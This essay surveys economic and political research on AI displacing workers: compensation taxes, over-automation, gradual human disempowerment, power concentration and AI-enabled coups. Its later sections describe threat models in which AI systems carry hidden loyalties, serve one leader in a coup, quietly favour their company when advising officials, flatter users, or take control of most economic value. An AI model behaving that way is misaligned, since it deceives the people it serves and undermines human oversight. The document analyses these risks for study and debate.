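They also point out that a country might not own the AI or the machines that work there. When income goes to foreign owners, inequality at home can look smaller because the statistics exclude those owners, but the country is poorer. The same would be true if autonomous AI systems kept the income. The comparison shows only the direction of effects, not their size, because the model does not specify people's preferences or the structure of markets. It is better evidence against relying on a software tax than for any particular rate of capital tax.

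### Compensation when one company controls AI

The amount available to share also depends on who sells AI. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) divide workers into those AI can replace (such as translators and customer service staff), those who build AI, and those in neither group (such as nurses). Once AI is productive enough to compete, replaceable workers can earn no more than the price of AI that does the same job, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Builders' wages rise faster than output, and the third group's wages rise in line with it.

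The figures below follow from Jackson and Kanik's equations for a simple case in which AI producers compete, only builders make AI, and there are equal numbers of replaceable workers and builders, who start on the same wage. AI productivity is 1 when firms begin to adopt AI.

| AI productivity | Output | Wage of replaceable workers | Wage of builders | Tax on builders that restores the old wage | Tax on builders that equalises incomes |
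|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 125 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 213 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

If the government only wants to protect replaceable workers from loss, the tax it needs peaks at 25% and then declines, because the builders' income grows faster than those workers' losses. If it wants everyone to share equally in the gains, the tax has to keep rising. People who retrained as builders would earn the higher wage, but retraining would not close the wage gap during this transition. With more builders, AI production would expand until the ratio between the two wages returned to its previous level.

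A monopolist would sell less AI at a higher price. This slows the fall in replaceable workers' wages, but it also lowers output, so there is less to share. Jackson and Kanik find that taxing the monopolist's profits does not at first raise enough to compensate these workers. Profit is the margin on each unit multiplied by the number of units sold, and both begin at zero when firms first adopt AI. Doubling a small productivity gain roughly quadruples profit but only doubles the workers' losses, so for very small gains the losses are larger than the profit. In a simulation with the same proportions as the table, profits do not cover the losses until AI is about 5.9 times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government also has to tax the builders or the owners of other scarce inputs, such as computing infrastructure.

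A cap on the price of AI, or a tax that took all of the monopolist's profit, would restore competitive output and let the government make every worker better off than under monopoly. Jackson and Kanik doubt that governments would choose either. Their result for the full tax also relies on the generous assumption that a company allowed to keep none of its profit would still produce the competitive amount. They also assume that people work just as much whatever the tax rate, which makes compensation look cheaper than it would be. The result about timing seems more robust, and it weighs against plans to compensate workers entirely out of AI companies' profits.

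### Why competing firms may automate too much

In these models, AI enlarges the economy and the government then divides the gains, but competition could destroy some of them first. Korinek and Stiglitz mention that better farming methods pushed down crop prices in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Farmers became too poor to move to the cities or buy factory goods, so urban workers suffered as well. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that something similar could happen with AI, even if every firm foresees it.

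In one of their illustrations, seven identical firms compete. In round figures, each job pays 100 and AI can do it for 30, a saving of 70 before the cost of fitting AI into the firm's operations. That cost rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to 100 for the hardest. A laid-off worker replaces 30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. The worker would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the seven firms' products, so each layoff costs the industry 35 in sales.

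The firm that lays off the worker bears only a seventh of that loss, which is 5, and its rivals bear the other 30. It therefore keeps automating until the next job would cost 65 to fit in, by which point it has automated 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole 35 and stop at 35%. The gap between the two rates is

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) / *k*,

where *ℓ* is the spending lost per layoff (35), *N* is the number of firms (7) and *k* measures how steeply the cost of fitting in AI rises (100). More competitors make the gap wider, and a single firm with no rivals would have no gap at all.

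Foreseeing the outcome does not stop firms from automating, because each extra automated job saves a firm 70 and costs it 5 in sales, whatever its rivals do. An agreement to limit automation would not last either, since each firm would profit from breaking it.

| Share of jobs automated | Workers' income per original job | Owners' extra profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 35% (firms decide together) | 75.5 | 6.1 |
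| 65% (firms compete) | 54.5 | 1.6 |

Competition leaves workers 21 worse off than joint restraint would, and owners 4.5 worse off. If the government took the owners' entire extra profit and gave it to the workers, the workers would have 56.1, still far below 75.5. Transfers can't make up the difference because more than 25 per job in income no longer exists. If each layoff cost the industry more in sales than it saved in wages, and integrating AI cost nothing, every firm would automate fully and end up with less profit than if none had automated.

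Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income does not change the firms' behaviour. It adds the same amount to spending however many jobs a firm automates, so the firm still stops at 65%. A tax on profits also fails, because the choice that maximises profit before tax also maximises it after tax. Retraining and profit-sharing narrow the gap, but in the model only a tax on each automated job closes it. The right rate here is 30, the loss that a layoff imposes on rivals, and the government could spend the revenue on retraining. A country that acted alone might push automation abroad.

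The size of the loss is open to doubt. In the basic model, firms make the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so weaker demand only lowers the price. Buyers benefit from the lower price, but the calculation includes only the money incomes of workers and owners. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this problem when they let AI raise output as well. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profit in the industry, though a smaller gap remains if they do. It has no central bank to respond to a slump in demand. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead, but workers who lost their jobs in past waves mostly suffered large and lasting losses of pay.

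A clear sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say this would require larger and faster displacement than had occurred when they published the paper in March 2026. The basic mechanism, that firms ignore the harm they do to their rivals' sales, is plausible even if its effect turns out to be small.

Their model and Jackson and Kanik's concern different markets, so the two conclusions about competition can both be true. Competition among companies that sell AI makes it cheaper and raises output, while competition among companies that use AI may lead them to lay off too many people. A government could both break up an AI monopoly and tax automation. Over-automation would still be a normal-state harm, but it calls for action before the layoffs as well as compensation afterwards.

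### The reply that humans keep the vote

Some legal scholars have applied this reasoning to gradual disempowerment. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. They consider the objection that such companies would grow rich and leave humans with little influence over the economy.

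Proponents of A-corps reply that someone will receive the returns from automation, and that without A-corps it might well be a few AI developers. A government could tax the assets of A-corps and pay the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less damage than taxes on people, since they may not lead AI systems to work less. The proposal would also make evasion harder, because a public register would show tax officials who owns each A-corp.

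Arbel and colleagues rely on politics to address losses of influence that money cannot fix. They expect humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Humans could then ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it has a record of trustworthy behaviour. They could also require developers to train AI systems in varied ways, so that the systems do not all end up with the same goals.

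This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that rich AI companies would automatically end democracy. A parliament can regulate companies much richer than any of its members, and the Supreme Court ruled against Standard Oil despite its wealth. But Arbel and colleagues spend only a couple of paragraphs of a long article about legal identity on this reply, and they assume, without explaining why, that the vote would remain effective once the government no longer needed voters' work or taxes. People who worry about disempowerment doubt this, though they mostly expect people to keep the legal right to vote.

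### A government that keeps paying

All of these remedies require a government that is able to collect the money and willing to keep paying it out. Korinek and Stiglitz do not analyze political questions, though they warn that innovators may use their growing wealth to resist redistribution. They add that workers may understandably doubt innovators' promises to support them once the innovators are rich enough. Growiec and colleagues assume that AI does not take over. Jackson and Kanik allow for political limits on how heavily a government can tax a monopolist, but they treat those limits as fixed and do not consider whether AI would tighten them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model covers a single period, so no later government can repeal the automation tax.

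In the two-state model, these policies reduce what people lose while society is in the normal state. None of the economic models includes a yearly risk of leaving that state, so they don't estimate whether compensation would lower the risk. In the example of the economy that grows from 100 to 300, suppose wages later fall to zero and the government pays workers 60 a year to keep them as well off as they were before AI. The models assume that the government would keep paying, but the owners would gain 60 a year if the payments stopped, and the workers could no longer respond by striking.

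## The view that all humans could gradually lose influence

A government will keep paying people who have lost their jobs only if it has a reason to. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have treated ordinary people well largely because those institutions needed them. If AI ends that need, they think people could eventually lose all influence, even if no AI system rebels or seeks power.

### The six claims

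The argument has six steps. In the paper's vocabulary, an institution is "aligned" if it broadly does what people want.

| Claim | Observation or prediction |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, governments and other large systems are fairly well aligned, though nothing guarantees it | Observation |
| 2. They are aligned because people steer them and because they depend on people's work and thought | Explanation of past observations |
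| 3. If they depend less on people, both sources of alignment will weaken | Prediction |
| 4. Where they already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Observation, then prediction |
| 5. They affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others | Observation, then prediction |
| 6. Together, these changes would probably leave humans unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to survive | Prediction |

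The first claim is about results and does not imply that people have much control. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people's control over their states is already weak. North Koreans would have replaced their government long ago if they could. But if people in richer countries live well without much control, something else must explain why, and the second claim is one possible explanation.

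Online video illustrates the fourth claim. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and its makers know it is clickbait, but anyone who switches to long educational videos loses views. AI that is better at winning views would make this worse, even if it did exactly what each video-maker asked. Duvenaud adds that AI could also help people see such problems and agree on solutions, and he thinks it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

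A reader could accept the first five claims and still reject the sixth, because a process that weakens human influence might leave much of it intact. The argument also assumes that AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, including making decisions and keeping others company. If people stayed essential in even a few large areas of work, institutions would still have to bargain with them.

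### Explicit and implicit alignment

Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering an institution, for example by voting for a party or choosing which shop to buy from. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people's work and cooperation. A government that wants a productive economy has to keep its workers healthy, literate and fairly free to move around, whichever party they vote for.

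In a hypothetical town, a mining company employs 2,000 people and pays for a clinic, a school and clean water, because otherwise the miners would leave. The elected council asks for these services and usually gets them, so the residents conclude that their council is effective. Then the company installs machines and needs only 40 technicians, who fly in for a week at a time. The council makes the same requests with the same legal powers, but the company closes the clinic. Until then the company had always needed the miners, so the residents could not tell how much of the council's success came from that need and how much from the council itself.

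Kulveit and colleagues think whole societies are in the same position. No large economy or state has ever run without human labour, so nobody has seen what people can achieve through votes and purchases when their labour isn't needed. States funded mainly by oil come closest, but even they need people to staff their ministries and armies. The lack of precedent is a good reason not to assume that elections will keep working as they have, but it is much weaker evidence that they will fail.

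Some implicit alignment comes from the judgement of an institution's staff. A claims handler who sees that a badly written rule would deny a widow a fair payment may find a way round it. Managers never planned for this and may not know it happens. If they replace the handler with software that follows the rule exactly, the company becomes a little harsher without anyone deciding that it should.

The paper's main data measure how much the economy depends on people now. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Firms therefore need people both as customers and as workers. Most households pay for what they buy out of wages, so people who lose their wages also lose much of their influence as customers. But the figures cannot show what would happen if the labour share collapsed. Consumer spending might stay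 at 70% if people received dividends or benefits instead of wages, or if a few very rich households did most of the spending.

### Why firms would stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would push people out of the economy. These pressures affect the insurance company that employed one member of the couple in the earlier example.

Competition is the most familiar of the four. As in the production web, an insurer that keeps its staff will lose customers to rivals that automate, and the same pressure later reaches its managers. Duvenaud compares using a human surgeon, once machines are better, to letting a child operate on "Take Your Kid to Work Day". At that point, even people who care about human control would think it irresponsible to put a human in charge of anything important.

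*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams let the assistant's judgement replace their own, and the teams still win business because they are faster, important work could stop reflecting human values while humans are still doing it.

AI is also easy to copy. The insurer might need a year to train each claims handler, but once one AI system can do the job, the insurer can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power. People in a declining occupation have usually had some years to retire or retrain as employers replaced them a few at a time. Copying could make that period much shorter.

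The third pressure is that governments regulate human work much more heavily than AI. Suppose a claims handler costs the insurer 100 a day, of which 25 is payroll tax and the cost of complying with employment law. An AI system doing the same work costs 90, with no such charges. The insurer saves 10 by switching, although the human's work uses only 75 in real resources and the AI's uses 90. The rules that protect employees can therefore lead firms to replace them too early. A government could correct this by taxing AI or by taxing labour less, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will develop faster than regulators can adapt.

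Finally, people may stop investing in human skills before AI can replace those skills. Suppose a course costs a student 60 and raises her pay by 5 a year. Over a 30-year career she gains 150, so the course is worthwhile. If she expects AI to take over the occupation in ten years, she expects to gain only 50, less than the course costs, and does not enrol. Schools and employers make similar calculations, and the supply of skilled people shrinks. Firms then find it harder to hire good staff and automate sooner, so the expectation of automation helps bring it about. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that once people have lost the skills, restoring them may cost too much.

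Many economists would object that there is always some wage at which it pays to employ a person, even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but says that in practice hiring people takes time and trouble, and that firms do not want to employ 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. The wage could also fall below what it costs a person to live.

Governments could require firms to keep humans in certain roles. According to Wiblin's published highlights of the interview, Duvenaud expects politicians to promise this and then find that competition makes it impractical. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since rich countries banned child labour even though it was cheap and other countries kept using it. Child labour may have been an easier case, though, because most of those countries needed children's work less by then, whereas a country that refused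 to use AI might fall far behind its rivals in income and military strength.

### How growth can hide a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs.

Economic theory gives fairly good support for relative disempowerment if AI can do all valuable work. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all such work. As computing power grows, wages approach the cost of the computing that would do the same work, and the labour share approaches zero. In the simplest case, suppose all human workers together produce as much as one unit of computing power. People then produce half of the economy's output when it has one unit of computing power and 1% when it has 99, but their pay is the same in both cases.

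Absolute disempowerment also requires people and machines to compete for something scarce. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first, in which goods and services become much cheaper and people enjoy what he calls "our luxury apartments" while the machine economy keeps doubling in size. Eventually that economy runs short of land, power or some other basic resource, and people have to bid against machines for it, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario.

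The table uses invented figures to show how this could look to a household. Its income grows by 3% a year and the economy by 6%. The household needs a fixed amount of land, food and energy, which costs 10 in the first year. That cost rises as fast as the economy because machines use the same resources.

| Year | Household income | Cost of land, food and energy | Left over | Share of the economy, compared with the first year |
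|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100% |
| 25 | 209 | 43 | 166 | 49% |
| 50 | 438 | 184 | 254 | 24% |
| 75 | 918 | 791 | 127 | 12% |
| 80 | 1,064 | 1,058 | 6 | 10% |

The amount the household has left after paying for basics rises every year for the first 56 years, then falls. Soon after year 80, the household can no longer afford the basics, even though its income is more than ten times what it was at the start. Its relative position worsens from the first year, so by the time it has reason to complain, it has less than a quarter of its original economic weight to use in response.

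The result assumes that essentials rise in price as fast as the economy grows, but better technology might let people live on less land and energy. In the interview, Rob Wiblin also argued that people would surely have secured a share of the Earth by then, and that AI systems could easily spare it because the Earth is tiny compared with the resources in space. Duvenaud asked who could promise that. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single city government might protect the jungle, but if the city expands one plot at a time, whoever lives next to the last few trees has a reason to take them. He admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep some small income forever.

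Absolute disempowerment requires scarcity, rising prices and the failure of any agreement to protect people, so relative disempowerment looks much more likely. People would have reason to negotiate such an agreement early, because they would be in a weak position to negotiate after losing most of their influence.

### The state

States depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the military and police, and run the legal system. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all three kinds of dependence.

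A government that taxes wages loses money when people are ill, badly educated or out of work. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would lose more from a power cut at a data centre than from the closure of a hundred schools. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries largely because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Historians have other explanations for the spread of democracy, including mass protest and changes in moral beliefs.

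Security forces are the most direct case, because a ruler who relies on soldiers has to persuade them to obey. Duvenaud points out that if someone announces on the radio that they are the new president, people who know soldiers can call them to check whether it is true. If a few administrators control an army of robots, there are no soldiers to call. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose control over the state and then someone seizes power quickly, perhaps in a coup. In the two-state model, much of the harm from gradual disempowerment would then come from an increase in *h*, the yearly chance of falling into the bad state.

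If AI took over most of the work of drafting statutes and arguing and judging cases, laws could become so long and change so often that no legislator could follow them without AI's help. Parliament would keep its formal authority but have little real control over what it passed. Voters might be pleased at first. Duvenaud expects politicians who rely on AI advisers to represent people's interests better for a time, as politicians with good human advisers do now.

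People without jobs would still have time as a political resource. Duvenaud predicts that many would become full-time activists, because they could raise their income only by persuading the government to give their group more. He compares them to baby birds, each of which can eat only if another does not. Democracies can tolerate some disruption now because most people have to go to work, but he doubts that a state could survive if 30% or 40% of its people were free to block roads all day. Governments would restrict protest, and those that did might do better than the rest.

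Wiblin saw a tension in the idea that people would lose their political power because they had become so good at using it. Duvenaud agreed that this was his claim. But the same premise could support the opposite forecast, because a large, angry and well-advised part of the population might win, especially if it could still vote, and might force the government to share the proceeds of AI more widely. Duvenaud also conceded that groups need not compete if they can agree to demand a larger total.

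### Culture

Culture matters to the argument because it affects what people want and what they will accept. For most of history, beliefs and customs needed people to carry them, so a culture that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect whose ideal was to avoid violence and sex. He thinks this pressure against harmful cultures has already weakened, because people are richer and share more of one global culture.

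AI could weaken it further by producing culture. Systems that talk mainly to one another could develop and spread ideas that do not benefit people, and people who spend much of the day talking to AI would pick up some of these ideas. They might come to think it selfish to keep an acre of land for one family when the same energy could run millions of artificial minds. If so, they would give up their claims willingly, without coercion. It would be hard to tell whether they had been manipulated or had changed their minds for good reasons, as people did about slavery.

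### Mutual reinforcement

If people lost influence only in the economy, they could use the state to get it back, for example by passing laws that protect jobs. A strong public dislike of automation would help them. Kulveit and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they expect power in each system to be used to gain power in the others. AI companies can use their profits to lobby governments and shape public opinion. Governments that depend on those companies can give them subsidies and lighter rules, and can influence what schools teach. People who have grown fond of AI companions may vote for politicians who favour AI and buy from companies that use it.

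It doesn't follow that the process would run until people had no influence left. That depends on how strong the links are. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and each point lost in the economy costs them half a point in politics. Each point lost in politics then costs another half a point in the economy. The first 10 points lead to a further loss of 2.5, then about 0.6, and so on. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two links, the total economic loss is

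10 / (1 − *ab*),

which is 13.3 when both links are 0.5. With links of 0.9 it is 53. If both are 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the last, and the losses continue until people have nothing left to lose.

The links could also have opposite signs. People might respond to each lost point of economic influence by organising and gaining half a point of political influence. If they use that to recover some of their economic influence, the total economic loss is only 8 points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out such resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many links that would make matters worse, but they do not estimate the strength of any, so their argument shows that a runaway loss is possible but not how likely it is.

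### How a remedy can shift the burden

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one system to fix another shifts the burden of protecting people onto the system doing the fixing, which then has to be more trustworthy than before. The couple who lost their jobs show how this could happen.

The yearly payment of 70,000 solves their money problem, but they now get almost everything they live on from a government that no longer needs them. People therefore need the state to serve their interests well when it has lost one of its main reasons to do so.

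Suppose the AI companies, which now pay most of the country's tax, threaten to move abroad. The government relaxes the rules on AI to keep them, protesters block roads outside the data centres, and parliament passes a law that stops payments for a year to anyone convicted of blocking a road. Many voters think this is reasonable. The couple disagree, but they stay at home because they have no other income and no job to go back to. With fewer people protesting, the government can more easily attach another condition to the payments. It might require people to accept an AI adviser that reports benefit fraud, or to move out of cities where land is expensive.

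The government in this story stays within the law and may mean well. It gained leverage over the couple when it began paying them, even though the payments were meant to protect them. If an employer had sacked them for protesting, they could have applied for many other jobs, but they have nowhere else to apply if the state cuts off their payments.

Events could easily go differently. If most voters receive the payment, a party that promised to make it unconditional should do well, and a constitution could protect it. But the payment would then depend on elections and courts. Elections depend on what voters hear and believe, and by then much of that may come from AI systems. Courts depend on police or soldiers to enforce their rulings. Kulveit and colleagues do not conclude that governments should refuse to support people who lose their jobs. The same payment would be much safer in a country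 that had first strengthened the institutions people would come to depend on.

### Analogies, remedies and the missing plan

Apart from the figures on wages and consumer spending, most of the paper's evidence consists of analogies with oil states and with institutions that have served people badly. The interview adds the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land, had the best political connections and often knew the new entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. As Duvenaud understands it, they even ended up slightly poorer. This is a good example of relative disempowerment, since they lost their position despite these advantages while the economy grew. It is much less persuasive about absolute disempowerment, because most aristocratic families went on living very comfortably and the influence they lost went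 to other humans.

Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure how much influence people have, limit the influence of AI, strengthen the ways people steer institutions, and study how to align whole societies as well as single AI systems. Measuring influence is difficult. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any power, so figures on AI use alone are weak evidence of disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the concept still needs a clear formal definition, even for military AI alone, and that people might not detect small losses of control until they had given up their authority.

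Well-aligned AI could warn people that they were losing influence and advise them on how to vote, invest or organise. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as they have before major wars. Governments and companies may also refuse to let the public have AI that is fully loyal to its users, because it could help them organise a protest or a coup. The public would then have restricted versions, while the government's AI did whatever the government asked.

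Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They repeated this in *Position*, the version they published at a machine learning conference in July 2025. Their proposals are therefore mostly suggestions for research, and nobody has shown they would work. The lack of a plan does not make the process more likely, because people have often solved problems for which they had no plan at first. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Wiblin's summary. That figure is a personal judgement about everything that could go wrong with AI, including sudden takeovers, and does not come from a model of gradual disempowerment.

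Most of the argument so far applies to people who have to work for a living or depend on the state. It is weaker for those who own the AI companies or command the robots, and Davidson objects that some of them would probably stay in control.

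## The view that a few people keep power and the rest lose it

Even if AI did all the work, people would still own the AI companies and lead the governments, at least at first. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks this small group would probably stay in control while nearly everyone else lost it, an outcome called power concentration. Davidson accepts much of what Kulveit and colleagues predict for ordinary people, including the end of wages and of governments' economic reasons to serve their citizens, but thinks power concentration is more likely than everyone losing influence.

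### Why some humans might stay in charge

Davidson first argues that if AI does all the work and earns nothing for itself, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems might earn wages, but firms can build more computing power quickly, so competition among AI systems could push those wages down to what it costs to run them. Governments could also tax the wages at more than 50%. Competition doesn't force owners to give up their property either, because an owner who lets AI run a business unsupervised but keeps the profits can compete just as well as one who lets the AI keep them. Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people would own much capital. Whether wealth would keep even those people in control is a separate dispute.

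The argument about culture is similar. AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money would still choose what to pay for. Anyone whom AI manipulated into a miserable life would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that culture shapes what customers want, and gave the example of anonymous social media accounts, run by people with hardly any money, that can influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI that produced the culture. That ownership would protect the owners more than the people who watch and read what the AI produces.

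Davidson's main objection is that a few dozen people would control the governments and AI companies that matter most, and they could act to avoid losing that control. If researchers had solved alignment, these leaders could ask a truthful AI adviser where their policies were heading, and it would warn them if they were about to lose control. They would then have a strong reason to stop, and there would be few enough of them to agree on how. Five leaders form only 10 pairs that might fall out, compared with 44,850 pairs among 300 leaders.

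They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose, with invented figures, that two leaders each gain 10 a year while both keep their AI under close supervision. A leader who drops the supervision gains 15 that year, because the AI works faster. The other leader then does the same, and from the next year both gain only 4. If each year counts *δ* times as much as the year before, keeping the agreement is worth

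10 / (1 − *δ*),

and breaking it is worth

15 + 4*δ* / (1 − *δ*).

Keeping the agreement is better whenever *δ* is above 5/11, or about 0.45. Anyone who cares about next year at least half as much as this year would keep it.

This changes if the leader who breaks the agreement gains a lasting advantage. If that leader went on to gain 12 a year, breaking the agreement would be the better choice for any value of *δ*, and each leader would have reason to break it first. Davidson's optimism about coordination therefore depends on nobody being able to gain a lasting lead.

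Davidson guesses that scenarios in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power are about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson gives no calculation for this figure and spent only a couple of days on the notes, so the guess is best read as a statement about which problem deserves more attention.

### How leaders could lose control anyway

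The co-author doubted that a few dozen people control states and large companies. The person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the organisation, so its AI would also be built to serve the organisation. For example, the British tax authority descends from bodies that collected customs duties for thirteenth-century kings. Those kings could spend the money in ways that today's King cannot.

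This reply seems stronger for some leaders than for others. A company's AI might well put profits ahead of the wishes of a chief executive whom the board can dismiss. A dictator, or a founder who holds most of the votes in a company, could more easily have the AI built to obey one person. If so, the leaders most likely to keep control are those who are already accountable to nobody.

Leaders might also give up control knowingly, in exchange for a century of wealth and power. Another co-author added that such deals put pressure on leaders who refuse them. Suppose two leaders start with equal resources. One hands everything to a fast but poorly aligned AI, and those resources grow by 10% a year. The other insists on supervision and gets 6%. After 50 years the careful leader has about 14% of the combined total, and may be too weak to protect even that. The co-author also pointed out that leaders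 who would all gain from cooperating still have to decide how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

Davidson tried to make the best case for the opposing view. In this scenario, about 20 companies lead in AI and countries form several rival blocs, so hundreds of people would have to agree. The most competitive AI systems give their users a little of what they want and take more than 99% of the value for purposes no human cares about. People adopt beliefs that justify using these systems and dismiss anyone who objects. Countries cannot make binding agreements because each would have to let a foreign AI inspect its systems, and nobody trusts such an AI.

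Davidson found the result more persuasive than expected, but still unlikely. Beliefs often change because older generations die, and Davidson expects people to live much longer. Davidson was even more doubtful about a version in which alignment is solved and companies sell AI that flatters people, then end up believing it themselves. The companies' employees would have good reasons to want the truth and could use honest models internally.

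Part of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. The first co-author thinks humans could gradually lose power even if AI does what its developers want and handles conflicts between them tolerably well. Davidson has a higher standard in mind, in which AI also tells people the truth about their long-term interests. Preventing a few people from ruling the world could also make it somewhat easier for everyone to lose power together, because the more people share control over AI, the harder it is for them to coordinate against losing it.

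### Slow concentration

Davidson finds the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* much more convincing as a description of how most people could lose power while a few kept it. Nobody would have to plan this. If people who owned capital or controlled AI let competition continue, everyone else would lose influence.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a similar process in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They take the name from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to end up badly governed. A rentier state lives on resource income and depends little on its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to pay for their education or listen to them. Drago and Laine think AI could give governments and companies in every country the same incentives, because their income would come from AI.

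Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up. An accounting firm might first stop hiring trainees, then lay off its accountants and finally replace most of its managers. People who start without capital would lose the usual way of getting ahead, since nobody would pay for their talent. Drago and Laine do not regard any of this as inevitable. They recommend strengthening democratic institutions, spreading AI that makes people more productive, and building defences against AI disasters so that governments have less reason to centralise the technology. Their argument explains why powerful people might neglect everyone else, but it doesn't determine how many powerful people there would be.

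In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores a more extreme outcome, which he treats as a tail risk (unlikely but catastrophic). He identifies three mechanisms that could amplify AI's effects.

Economic concentration could lead to political power. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. With that advantage, the companies could buy up firms in energy, logistics and other industries, until a few groups based mainly in the United States and China owned much of the world economy. Because AI matters for national security, these groups would also become partners of the state. They could then put pressure on a country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, though here the owners could make a threat that used to come from workers.

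The dependence between classes could also end, for much the same reasons Kulveit and colleagues give. Carvalho notes that after industrialisation, advanced economies built welfare states partly to prevent revolutions. If robots and AI supplied production and military power, elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. They might withdraw into private estates and stop feeling part of the same society as everyone else.

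Finally, human productivity could collapse. People might become less capable as AI improves, although forecasts often compare AI with a fixed level of human ability. Carvalho mentions that people would have less incentive to train, which Kulveit and colleagues also expect, and that young people would have fewer successful humans to learn from. AI could then overtake people sooner, even at tasks where people had an advantage. The economy might even shrink, contrary to the usual assumption that AI would at least produce more wealth to share.

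Of the three mechanisms, only economic concentration depends on leading AI companies being hard to catch up with. Carvalho argues that competition policy is an important remedy but acknowledges that it would not stop the other two. The claim that elites would have *no* incentive to pay for a basic income is probably too strong. If their wealth grew a thousandfold, they could support everyone at little cost to themselves, and some would do so out of kindness or caution. Carvalho's closest precedent for the worst case is the destruction of indigenous societies under colonialism. It shows that people can treat others terribly when they do not need them, although the colonisers also wanted land that was already occupied.

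Power can become concentrated slowly without anyone appearing to abuse it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes a fictional story in which the US government puts AI development under a council of officials and executives. A company called Apex holds three of the nine seats and provides the council's computers, security and AI advisers. By 2035 the advisers draft most proposals and evaluate the options, while quietly favouring Apex, so the company's executives no longer need to seize the council outright, though they could.

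### Sudden seizures

A coup, by contrast, needs somebody to decide to carry it out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways AI could make one easier. Leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that others use. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is good at planning attacks, hacking or designing weapons.

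Davidson and colleagues compare this with the familiar fear that AI will seize power for itself. In both cases, humanity builds AI far more capable than people and that AI takes control, but here it works for a small group. They focus on someone seizing power in a single country, but think someone who wanted to rule the world might begin with a coup in whichever country led in AI.

The main difference from earlier coups is that AI could reduce the number of people required. Large projects have needed many willing people, some of whom could refuse or warn others. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. A group with enough AI workers could do without these people. But seizing one government would not by itself give anyone control over all the world's important decisions.

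A company might get into this position if it gained a large enough lead. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, writes that the top AI companies have stayed within a few months of each other. If AI began to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in ability. Police forces and armies might then depend on one company's AI for defence against that same AI. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to put obeying the law above obeying the company. A commenter thought the government would more likely nationalise the companies, or at least take close control of them, which would move the danger from executives to politicians.

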